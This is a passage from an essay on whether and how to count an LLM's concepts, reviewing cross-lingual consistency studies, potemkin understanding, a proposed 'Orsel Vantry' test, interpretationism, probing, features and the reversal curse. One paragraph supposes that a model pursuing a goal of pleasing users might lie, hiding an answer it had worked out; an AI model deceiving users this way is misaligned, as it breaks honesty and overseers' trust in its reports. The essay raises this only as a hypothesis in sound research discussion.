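One model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, and none of them affects the others unless a developer has added shared memory. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the research on these systems presupposes which system is which but has no framework for counting them. They propose four levels of analysis, inspired by how we count software and by social epistemology, the study of the social side of knowledge.

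When we count an agent's concepts, the agent could be the model (the program and the numbers fixed in it by training), a single conversation or a character. Suppose the model answers in one conversation that Rabat is the capital of Morocco and in another that Marrakesh is. If the model is the agent, it contradicts itself, like the man with the brother. If each conversation is a separate agent, the two merely disagree, as Anna and her brother do about rattlesnakes. If we told the model to play an ignorant tourist in the second conversation, the wrong answer may belong only to the tourist, just as an actor's lines are not evidence of what the actor believes.

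Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about which of these things can mean anything by its words. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions. They differ partly in whether they attribute meaning to the language model itself or to the chatbot that developers make by training it further on feedback, and partly in whether they treat meaning as inferential or referential. We can't settle this by asking the system what it is. According to *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs*, an AI can identify with a persona or with a whole family of models, and telling it which to identify with can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

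We can define the agent differently for different purposes, but we need to choose a definition before we start counting cases. Goodsell's criterion covers only beliefs held at the same time, so the clearest case is two statements that a model accepts within one conversation. Two facts that it learned in training may also qualify, since whatever stores them is present throughout. But answers from two separate conversations don't show that a single agent held both beliefs and failed to combine them.

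### Paraphrases and translations

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) drew on Frege to reason that an agent that knows two expressions are interchangeable should give the same answer whichever one we use. They tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. The model produced the translations and paraphrases itself, so that the two versions of each question would be equivalent by its own standard. They also asked the same English questions twice to measure how often the answer changed by chance.

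The first questions were about simple facts, such as where companies have their headquarters and who won Olympic medals. On downhill skiing medals, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when an English question was repeated word for word, but only 61.5% of the time when it was paraphrased in English. When asked who won the women's bronze in 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli in reply to one wording and Karin Dedler in reply to the other.

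Bad translation explains little of the inconsistency. Native speakers judged most of the translated instructions and question templates to be correct, and when Ohmer and colleagues kept only the best translations of the longer test material, consistency changed by less than three percentage points. Misread instructions explain more. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Its answers to the English and German versions matched only 51.2% of the time. They matched 57.9% of the time when only the instructions were translated, and 88.5% when only the sentences were. So most of the inconsistency in this task came from how the model responded to the German instructions.

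None of this shows that the model has two concepts of a skier or a company. A question and its paraphrase usually contain the same name, and the model itself wrote the paraphrase. No one tested whether it would combine two premises. Lapses better explain the skiing answers, since most of the wrong names belonged to people who had won another medal in the same event or had won a different event.

Another result favours fragmentation. GPT-3.5 usually did relatively better when a question was in the language of the country it was about. When asked in Dutch when Dutch writers were born, for example, it scored almost four points above its average for those writers across all the languages. So some of its information seems to have been easier to use in one language than in another, just as the diner's knowledge of sea cucumbers was easier to use in an exam than in a restaurant.

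### Do newer models still disagree across languages?

Newer models still give inconsistent answers, though the strongest do so less. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports an October 2025 test of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on doctoral entrance questions in electrical and computer engineering. Researchers found no detectable overall difference in accuracy between Persian and English, but on up to a fifth of the questions, a model was right in one language and wrong in the other.

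If a model had an 80% chance of being right on every question in each language, independently, it would be right in exactly one language on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions. The observed figure, a fifth, is well below this, so the answers seem to be connected, but perhaps only because some questions are easy in both languages and others are hard in both. The models also answered each question only once per language. If a model is right 90% of the time on a given question, two attempts in the same language will differ in correctness 18% of the time. Without a same-language baseline like the one Ohmer and colleagues used, we can't tell how many of the differences came from the change of language.

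In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) asked four models questions in six languages about people and places, repeating each question twenty times, and compared how the answers were distributed. His measure is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It averaged 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. It was also much higher for questions about people's occupations (0.41) than for those about capital cities (0.13).

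Many of these differences aren't contradictions, because a person can have two nationalities or several occupations. In eight of nine comparisons, Manev also shifted one model's English answers towards its German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones by telling it to answer from the perspective of someone who spoke that language. The model could therefore give the other answers in English but normally didn't, so Manev calls the inconsistency at least partly "a selection problem". This result fits one concept in a fragmented mind better than two concepts, because he didn't tell the model that the German and English names stood for the same person.

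Some disagreement has an even simpler source, which is that a model may answer "true" more readily in one language than in another. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, asked five mostly small models to judge true and false statements in eight languages. They made some of the false statements by replacing the subject of a true statement with a random one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, accepted 80% of the true statements in English and 88% in Korean, so it seemed to do slightly better in Korean. But it rejected 70% of the false statements with random subjects in English and only 25% in Korean. A model that answers "true" to most statements in Korean will contradict its English answers on many subjects, whatever concepts it has.

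Models differ widely in how consistently they answer political questions across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' answers on Swiss votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Mistral did so on only 50%. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions it refused to answer. Counting those refusals as noes would lower it to about 48%. An observer who leaves out refusals may therefore see a conflict that is partly due to which questions the model answered.

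Greater agreement between a model's answers in two languages may simply reflect greater accuracy, since a model that answers every question correctly in both will always give matching answers. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) accounts for this by sorting pairs of answers into those that are both right, both wrong, or right in only one language. But accuracy and agreement don't always go together. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training models on the same facts in twelve languages. The method that gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training did not give the highest consistency.

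*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a measure that gives no credit for being wrong in both languages, which makes sense if we want reliable fact-checking. But shared errors are more useful for counting concepts. A model could learn that Rabat is the capital of Morocco separately from English and German texts. It is less likely to learn separately from both that the capital is Marrakesh, so if it gives that answer in both languages, the two answers probably have a common source. GPT-3.5 was always less consistent on questions it got wrong in English, and Ohmer and colleagues infer that some of its matching correct answers were independent of each other.

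### How far Pierre's case fits

Suppose a model writes that London is pretty when we ask in French and that London is not pretty when we ask in English. This looks like Pierre's case. If we are willing to attribute beliefs to the model, ordinary translation lets us attribute contradictory beliefs about London to it, as it did for Pierre.

The main difference is that a model that translates between French and English will normally render "Londres" as "London", so the sentence "Londres is London", which would change Pierre's mind, would give the model no new information. A closer match to Pierre's case would be an obscure person whose name looks different in, say, Bulgarian and English texts. A model might answer questions about the person under both names but fail to connect the names even when both appear in the same prompt. Experiments with questions about famous people and capital cities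 are unlikely to reveal such cases.

Pierre also learned English without translating, but a model may reason in another language before it answers in French. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that this reasoning is typically in English by default. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) finds that the language a model reasons in often differs from the language of its answer. An exception is MiMo-V2-Flash, which reasoned in the language of the question between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the language. Grouping a model's answers by language therefore doesn't group them by how the model reached them, whereas Pierre's "Londres" and "London" mark a division in his thinking.

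A third difference is that translation may change the question. Kripke could assume that "jolie" and "pretty" mean the same, but *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that some disagreements between languages come purely from differences in what the words mean. A model whose answers differ for this reason may have two concepts, as an English speaker has two concepts for the word "bank", but they would be concepts of different things, so its answers wouldn't conflict.

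An example in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) shows how hard it is to judge whether inconsistent answers reflect one concept or two. A model judged whether a trainer had a good excuse for a break in training, and it accepted the excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic. In Chinese and English, it gave the trainer's overwork and need for rest as reasons in favour. In Arabic, it treated the trainer's inability to continue as a reason against. In Russian, it accepted the excuse but described the trainer as inefficient. The model might have a different concept of an excuse in Arabic, or it might have one concept and different opinions about tired trainers. If the verdicts differed in the same way over many kinds of excuse, we would have more reason to think the concepts differed.

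### Breathing dentists and misapplied definitions

Models can also be inconsistent within one language. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, tested whether models judge events consistently as their descriptions become more general or more specific. In one example, a model rated it plausible that a person breathes but implausible that a dentist does. Some of the systems he tested were based on RoBERTa, a language model much older than today's chatbots.

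The missing inference is very simple, since dentists are people. But a second concept of breathing, or of people, would explain the pattern only if the model also treated dentists as distinct from people elsewhere. It seems more likely that the plausibility score was a poor guide to what the model could infer. People seldom write that a dentist is breathing, because readers take it for granted, and a model that learns from text may score an event partly by how often people mention it. We would learn more by giving the model "all people breathe" and "dentists are people" and asking what follows.

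Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing a whole inferential role in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*. They asked whether they could predict a model's answer to a question from its answers to related ones. For example, a model that answers correctly about mountains, trees and tundra should be more likely to answer correctly when asked whether mountain peaks usually rise above the tree line. To reduce the effect of wording, they asked each question in several ways, with several pairs of answer words, and took the answer with the highest probability. Consistency was low, though higher in larger models. Low consistency of this kind shows that a model's knowledge is patchy, but it isn't evidence of a second concept of a mountain, since a person can know a lot about trees and nothing about tree lines.

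More recent models show a gap between defining a concept and using it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would misclassify 50%, and failed about 40% of the tasks that required it to produce examples or edit them so that the concept did or did not apply. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it said no.

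Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend. They argue that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so we can usually test people with a few well-chosen questions. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write poems to match. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to each use that is correct under that interpretation and 0 to each use that is not. The right interpretation is *f*\*. A set of questions *S* is a good test for people if every human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* is *f*\* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on *S* but not everywhere.

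This definition is less suited to an agent that answers inconsistently. A function gives each input one value, but a model may classify the same poem as a haiku in only seven of ten conversations. We could assign it the more frequent answer, but that would hide the variation we need to know about. Failing to write a good line is also different from misjudging one. Many people who can define a sonnet would struggle to write one, and we wouldn't conclude that they have a second concept of a sonnet.

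The researchers tried to distinguish a stable misunderstanding from an incoherent one. They asked a model to produce an example or non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether the concept applied to it. A model that consistently used the same wrong rule would give matching responses. GPT-4o's responses conflicted about 32% of the time, but those of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, conflicted less than 2% of the time. In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's responses in that test differed from the expected ones about a third of the time. How coherent a model appears can therefore depend heavily on the task.

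Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That could explain GPT-4o's results, but so could a lapse in producing the example, followed by a correct judgement of it. The errors would support two concepts of a rhyme only if they followed a second rule, so that the model counted the same wrong pairs as rhymes whenever it was writing. If its judgements of the same pairs varied with no pattern, it might have no stable concept of a rhyme. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may point to things essential to what we mean by "concept". Newer models have replaced all seven that Mancoridis and colleagues tested on definitions, so the reported error rates are not a guide to what models do now.

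### A test with an invented name

Unlike these experiments, the test below gives a model two premises about one named individual and compares the effects of a reminder and an identity sentence, as we did for Peter and the other human cases. It uses an invented name because Kripke's puzzle is probably in the model's training data, and the model could answer questions about Paderewski from memory.

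We write two short documents about someone called Orsel Vantry. A chess club's newsletter contains these sentences:

1. Orsel Vantry teaches the beginners' class.
2. Orsel Vantry will be in Lisbon from 3 to 10 May.

The minutes of a harbour board contain these:

1. Orsel Vantry signs all mooring permits in person, and nobody else may sign them.
2. Orsel Vantry's telephone number is 4417.

We then ask, "On which dates in May will nobody be able to sign mooring permits?" The answer "3 to 10 May" requires combining the newsletter's sentence about Lisbon with the minutes' sentence about permits, and the model is very unlikely to guess it. A model that takes the documents to be about two different people should answer that the documents don't mention any such dates.

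We run the test in five versions, each in new conversations:

1. **One source.** We move the Lisbon sentence into the minutes. This shows how often the model draws the conclusion when nothing suggests that there are two people.
2. **Two sources.** We leave the sentence in the newsletter and add nothing.
3. **Reminder.** We repeat the sentences about Lisbon and permits, each with the name of its document, and add "The club prints the newsletter, and the board publishes the minutes."
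4. **Identity.** We repeat the same sentences and add "The Orsel Vantry in the newsletter is the Orsel Vantry in the minutes."
5. **Denial.** We repeat the same sentences and add "The Orsel Vantry in the newsletter is not the Orsel Vantry in the minutes."

The reminder and identity versions differ only in their last sentence, so if the model does much better in the identity version, the information that there is one person is probably the cause. We can start every version from the same state, so we don't need separate groups of subjects, as we would with people.

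One story isn't enough, since its name or dates might affect the result. We could write twenty stories of the same form and run each version of each story ten times, varying the order of the documents and the wording of the question. That gives 200 answers per version. If all 200 were independent and the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points. But if a model always gave the same answer to a given story, we would in effect have only twenty results and a standard error of about 11 points. Adding stories therefore helps more than repeating the same ones. We should also decide the numbers of stories and runs beforehand. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten scores for each statement in each language from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the choice of ten wasn't based on a calculation of how many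 were needed to detect a difference.

The percentages in the table are invented. The table shows how often a model might answer "3 to 10 May" in each version and what those results would support.

| One source | Two sources | Reminder | Identity | Denial | What this would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 8 | 10 | 94 | 2 | Two concepts of Vantry, which the model keeps apart until it learns that there is one person |
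| 95 | 92 | 94 | 95 | 4 | One concept, since the model trades on identity across the documents |
| 95 | 40 | 93 | 94 | 4 | One concept and fragmentation, since a reminder is enough |
| 55 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 3 | One concept with lapses, since failures are as common within one document |
| 95 | 50 | 51 | 94 | 3 | A grouping that may differ between conversations |
| 95 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 91 | Nothing about concepts, since the model combines the sentences even when told that there are two people |

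If the rates changed sharply with the order of the documents or the wording of the question, and no rule predicted the changes, that would be evidence that the model has no stable concept. We would then have no reason to attribute either one concept or two to it.

The 50% result for two sources needs a further test, because the number of concepts may depend on whether we count the inferences in one conversation or across all of them. The model might consistently treat Vantry as one in half of the conversations and as two in the other half. Each conversation would then have a definite number of concepts, even though the model as a whole did not. Alternatively, whether the model combines sentences from the two documents might vary from question to question within a conversation. To test this, we can ask a second question in the same conversation, "What number should someone call to reach the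 beginners' teacher?", which needs one sentence from each document. If the model combines the documents for each question independently half the time, it will do so for both questions in 25% of conversations, for one in 50% and for neither in 25%. If each conversation has a settled grouping, it will do so for both questions in about half of conversations and for neither in about half.

The second pattern wouldn't prove that the grouping existed before the first question. The model produces its second answer from text that includes its first, so the first answer may have created the grouping. We could check by asking the second question in a copy of the conversation without the first question and answer, though this would also remove any intermediate reasoning in which the model had settled on a grouping.

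If the model writes "assuming that these are the same person" before answering, it has used an identity premise and is not trading on identity. We should count those answers separately, and refusals too. All the invented names should also be about equally unusual. Two documents that mention an Orsel Vantry are probably about one person, but two that mention a John Smith may well not be. A model that keeps two John Smiths apart may simply be cautious, as Ball's example of the two Barry Smiths suggests it should be.

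Both documents are in the prompt, so the test applies to what happens within a conversation. To find out how a model groups information it learned in training, researchers could train copies of it on the two documents separately and then ask the question without showing either one. The reminder would have to mention the newsletter and the minutes without quoting them, because quoting them would give the model both premises again.

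## Can behaviour alone settle the question for a language model?

Suppose a model combines information about Orsel Vantry from the newsletter and the minutes in 60% of conversations, and further stories and questions don't show whether it has one concept of Vantry or two. On one philosophical view, there may be nothing more to discover. Another view is that the best evidence is inside the model, where we haven't yet looked.

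### The best interpretation of what the model does

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is just to behave in complex ways that those beliefs and desires best explain, and that what goes on inside the agent is not directly relevant. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), name Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett as prominent examples. On this view, an agent's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. We have to attribute the two together, so we can't infer from Anna's walk to the market that she believes Tom is there unless we also assume that she wants his bread.

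Beliefs contain concepts, so when we attribute beliefs to an agent, we also commit ourselves to how many concepts the agent has. We give Peter two concepts of Paderewski because this makes the best sense of what he says and does. Like a dispositionalist about fragments, an interpretationist can say that when two interpretations explain equally well everything an agent would do, neither misses a fact. Davidson compared choosing between such interpretations to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we can always translate "one concept, with a barrier between two sets of beliefs" into "two concepts, with a habit of combining them", then the number of concepts may also depend on which description we choose.

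This reasoning requires the competing explanations to fit all of the agent's possible behaviour equally well. The explanations of the 60% result fit the experiments so far equally well, but another experiment might favour one of them. Language models suit the interpretationist in this respect, because we can test a model in far more circumstances than we could test Peter.

### Is the behaviour stable enough to interpret?

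Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that its actions no longer look like ways of pursuing one goal. They suggest two replies, and both affect how we count concepts.

One reply is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. The agent that plays chess with us today wants to win and has no interest in poetry, although the same model wrote us a poem yesterday. Changes in behaviour between conversations then matter less, but each conversation gives us little evidence about the agent in it.

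The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and gives different answers to achieve it. Inconsistent outputs would then be evidence that the model lies, not that it has no beliefs. This would weaken our test, because a model might answer that the documents give no dates even though it had worked them out.

Coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs, provide better evidence of goals. They break a task into steps, test the results and revise their plans. They also seem to trade on identity when they act. If an agent reads in one file that a variable holds a customer's address, and uses this to correct an error in another file, it has treated two occurrences of the variable's name as standing for one thing. Goldstein and Levinstein find the competence of these agents hard to dismiss, but point out that users set the agents' goals and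 that an agent's training and instructions can conflict. They leave open whether such agents have stable enough dispositions for beliefs and desires.

How much should a model's failures count against it? Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a common argument from fragile behaviour:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
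2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, which no longer best explains its successes.

One reply is that a model's failure at a task shows that it lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with its having that capacity. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", and never see the letters separately, so its mistake may come from the form of the input rather than an inability to count. People also fail at tasks within their abilities. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

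The argument that a model has two concepts of Vantry because it failed to combine two documents has the same form, and the same reply applies. But the reply makes behaviour less informative. If we can explain any failure by the way the model receives words or by a distracting association, no failure will be strong evidence against its having a single concept. Grzankowski and colleagues mention interference between mechanisms as one reason a model might perform below its ability. To find out whether that happened on a particular occasion, we have to look at the mechanisms.

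### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply at each point. It searches for what the user has typed and prints the stored reply. He intended it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine's intelligence by how well it converses.

The machine will pass every version of our test if its database contains the answers that someone with one concept of Vantry would give. It will answer "3 to 10 May" when we ask about permits and "4417" when we ask for the beginners' teacher's number. The best interpretation of its behaviour is therefore that it has one concept of Vantry. But the two replies come from unrelated database entries, and changing one to say that Vantry is two people would leave the other unchanged. It would be more accurate to say that the machine has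 no concept of Vantry, or a separate one for each entry.

An interpretationist can accept that the machine has one concept, though few people find that plausible. She can instead require that an agent produce its behaviour in a more suitable way, but then behaviour alone doesn't settle the question. Or she can object that nobody could build the machine, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and pieces of words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of just 100 of them, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This makes the machine irrelevant to engineering, but the argument only requires that two systems could behave alike and differ inside.

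Language models don't just look up stored answers, as Block's machine does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that these models produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Søgaard argues that because a model can't store most of its training text, it must predict what comes next in some other way. A model can still have memorised a particular answer, so one correct answer may be no better evidence about its concepts than an entry in Block's database would be.

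### Conceptual role inside the system

Block's example suggests that concepts depend on how a system produces its answers. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a version of this view, on which a concept's role consists of relations among a system's internal states. For example, a postage stamp is roughly something we pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered, whatever it looks like, so the concept depends on those of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a way of paying, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Similarly, a symbol inside a system means AND only if it interacts in the right way with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE.

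They therefore argue that we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out what it means. We can't find this out from its architecture, its training data or the task it learned to perform. They still use behaviour as evidence, since success at many tasks requires getting the relations between concepts right. They also think that text contains enough clues for a model to learn these relations, because people's concepts shaped the text. In the same way, one can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, because gravity produced them.

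Millière and Buckner raise several objections. It is unclear whether the statistical patterns that a model learns amount to inferential roles or only simulate them. Block's own version of the theory also required a concept's role to connect perception with action, and a model that only reads and writes text has neither in any straightforward sense. Counting concepts raises a further problem. Piantadosi and Hill tell us to study relations among internal states, but we must first know when two occurrences are of the same state. The numbers in a neural network, like brain cells, don't come with labels, and Fodor faced the same problem with mental symbols.

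### What if the outputs mean nothing?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that words have literal meanings on an occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would therefore reject the question of how many concepts a model's term expresses. In their main example, Sita sees a sports bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment, but most people would still judge that she said something false. Her word "bat" expressed her concept of the animal, because that was the concept in the belief that led her to speak.

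They claim that a language model has nothing comparable because it encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whatever the word means. This is true only of the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a model starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, then uses the surrounding text to update it at each of many layers. After a few layers, the vector for "bat" in a text about caves can differ from the one in a text about cricket, and these later vectors guide the model's output. A model could therefore distinguish the two meanings of "bat" internally, as Sita does.

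Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have an objection that doesn't depend on the fixed vectors. The same structure can have many interpretations. An AND-gate is an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, but the 1s may stand for high voltages, bright lights or true sentences. So even a model whose use of "and" follows the introduction and elimination rules doesn't express conjunction unless the things it joins are already propositions. They conclude that users supply the meanings.

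This argument concerns what a model's states are about, but we can often count a model's components without knowing that. An engineer can count the AND-gates on a chip without deciding what the 1s represent. So even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, we can still ask whether a model handles its uses of "Vantry" with one internal component or two. But if they are right and concepts must have content, we shouldn't call those components concepts.

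### Finding a direction and changing it

The vector that a model computes for a word at a given layer is an activation. We can think of it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many researchers believe that models represent properties as directions in this space. Millière and Buckner describe how to find and test such a representation, using the example of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural:

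1. Give the model many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, and record its activations at one layer.
2. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from an activation whether the subject was singular or plural.
3. Try the probe on new sentences. If it does well, the activations carry the information.
4. Change this information in the activations, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the model now chooses the wrong form of the verb.

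The last step is necessary because a model may carry information that it never uses. If the probe has found a direction *v* with length 1, we can remove it from an activation *h* by calculating:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *h* · *v* is the amount of *h* that lies along *v*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), subtracting that amount of *v* from *h* leaves (0, 4). Adding a multiple of *v* instead makes the model behave as though the property were more strongly present.

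Researchers have tried both parts of the method on Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, about one mistake per 64-square board. When researchers changed the model's activations to "flip" a square, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

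We could adapt the method to Vantry by training a probe only on activations from newsletters to distinguish Vantry from other invented people, then testing it on activations from minutes. If the probe works there too, we would remove the direction it found and ask one question that needs only the newsletter and another that needs only the minutes. If the model has one representation of Vantry, both answers should get worse, while answers about other people should stay the same. If it has two, removing the newsletter direction should worsen only the answer to the newsletter question.

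One problem with this design is that the shared direction may represent the name rather than the person, since the name is spelled the same in both documents. Something in Peter's head must likewise recognise the word "Paderewski" in both circles. The denial version of the test, which tells the model that there are two Vantrys, is a control. If the model distinguishes the two people in its answers but still uses the same direction for both, the direction probably represents the name. To find a representation of the person, we would have to look for a direction that both documents share in the identity version but not in the denial version.

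Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which Feng and Steinhardt found that, on certain tasks, language models add a "binding ID" vector to their representations of each thing in the prompt and its attributes. If "Vantry" and "Lisbon" carry the same ID, the model treats Lisbon as belonging to Vantry. These IDs are rather like mental files, because they mark which pieces of information go together. We could check whether the Lisbon trip and the mooring permits have the same ID, and whether giving them different IDs stops the model from combining them. If changing the IDs did stop it, that would be much stronger evidence of one concept than the repeated name.

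Probes can also mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements (also reported by Millière and Buckner). The probes had apparently learned to detect something that tends to accompany truth, such as being a simple positive sentence. A probe trained on newsletters might learn to detect chess clubs instead of Vantry.

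### One feature for a bridge in many languages

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that models form internal representations that work in some ways like human concepts. Researchers call these representations features. The best-known example is a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, one of millions that researchers identified in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

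Researchers looked for three kinds of evidence that the feature was for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active when the bridge came up, including in descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", in texts in other languages and even in pictures. It reached its highest activity only for this bridge, which suggests that it wasn't a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When researchers artificially strengthened the feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even answering "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's.

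In a case like Pierre's, a model might give different answers about London in English and French. If one feature handles both "London" and "Londres", the model probably has one concept of the city, and something later in its processing causes the difference. But finding that the feature is active in both languages isn't enough to show this. We would also have to change the feature and see whether the model's answers changed in both languages.

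Similarity between languages is weaker evidence of a shared concept. Søgaard cites findings that word representations have a similar geometry in different languages. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "car" in English, the corresponding German words are similarly arranged. The match can be close enough for researchers to extract a bilingual dictionary without any examples of translation. But separate concepts in each language could also match this closely, just as two publishers' maps of Leeds match even though someone can write a note on one without changing the other. A single feature that affects answers in both languages is much harder to explain with separate concepts.

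Beckmann and Queloz think features underlie a form of understanding that consists in seeing connections between different appearances of one thing. They think a model can build on this by learning facts that connect features, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and sometimes principles that connect many facts. But they consider this understanding very different from ours, partly because models have parallel mechanisms, which are several processes that work side by side on the same task.

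Parallel mechanisms complicate our test. If a model has two routes to the answer about Vantry, we can remove the representation that one of them uses and see no change, because the other still works. Further research on Othello-GPT suggests that it relies on many separate and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method for working out the board. A model might handle the uses of a term in a similar way.

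### The reversal curse

A model that has learned from its training data that "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is", a problem called the reversal curse. This looks like a failure to use one concept of Mary Stone in two positions. Our behavioural interventions don't help much here, because telling the model that we mean the Mary Stone "who is Tom Smith's wife" gives away the answer.

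In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained small models in which they could control how many representations each person had. They gave every person and every relation its own learnable vector, with no name attached. They trained the models on facts in both directions about one set of people, from which the models could learn how reversal works. For a second set of people, they trained the models on facts in only one direction and tested them on the reverse direction.

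Wang and Sun scored each model by its mean reciprocal rank. An answer scores 1 if the model ranks the right person first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The scores ranged from 0.810 to 0.975, depending on the number of layers and the number of people in the first set. Language models with the standard design can therefore learn reversal when each person has a single representation from the start. When they attached names and trained models in the usual way, on text, the models again had difficulty with reversal.

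They conjecture that it has two causes. The first is that a model forms one representation of Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads about her, and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce her name. The two may not be connected, so what the model learns about her with one may not be available when it uses the other. The second is that training changes a person's representation only by adjusting connections that many people's representations share, so learning about one person also changes the representations of others.

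To see how this works, suppose that two people have representations *a* and *b*, and that lists of numbers α and β describe which shared connections each one uses. If *g*ₐ and *g*_b are the changes that would most improve the model's predictions about each person, and η is the size of the training step, then one step changes *a* by:

η(α · α)*g*ₐ + η(α · β)*g*_b

If the two people use entirely different connections, α · β is zero and *a* changes only as it should. If α · α is 1 and α · β is 0.3, the change to *a* also includes 30% of the change meant for *b*. People with similar names tend to use overlapping connections. Wang and Sun designed a model to predict representations instead of words, and its performance on reversal fell steadily as more people shared a first or last name.

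We can learn a good deal about the cause of the reversal curse from the experiment, but the results are compatible with the model having either one concept of Mary Stone or two. Wang and Sun describe the curse as a failure to bind representations of the same underlying entity, and their explanation suggests that the model has at least two representations of her. If we count concepts by internal representations, we should say that it has two concepts. But a person who learns a list of foreign words in one direction may also find it hard to translate them back, and we would say that she has trouble retrieving what she knows, not that she has two concepts of each word. If we count the model's concepts the same way, it may have one concept of Mary Stone and limited access to the information about her.

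Similar names have an effect like that of a confused term, because information about one person affects the model's representation of another. The match is again inexact, since Fred takes two ants for one, whereas a model may answer most questions about two similarly named people correctly and still have slightly mixed representations of them.

### When one feature becomes several

Researchers found the bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rewrite each activation of a language model as a sum of a few items from a long list:

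*h* ≈ *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + *c*₃*d*₃ + …

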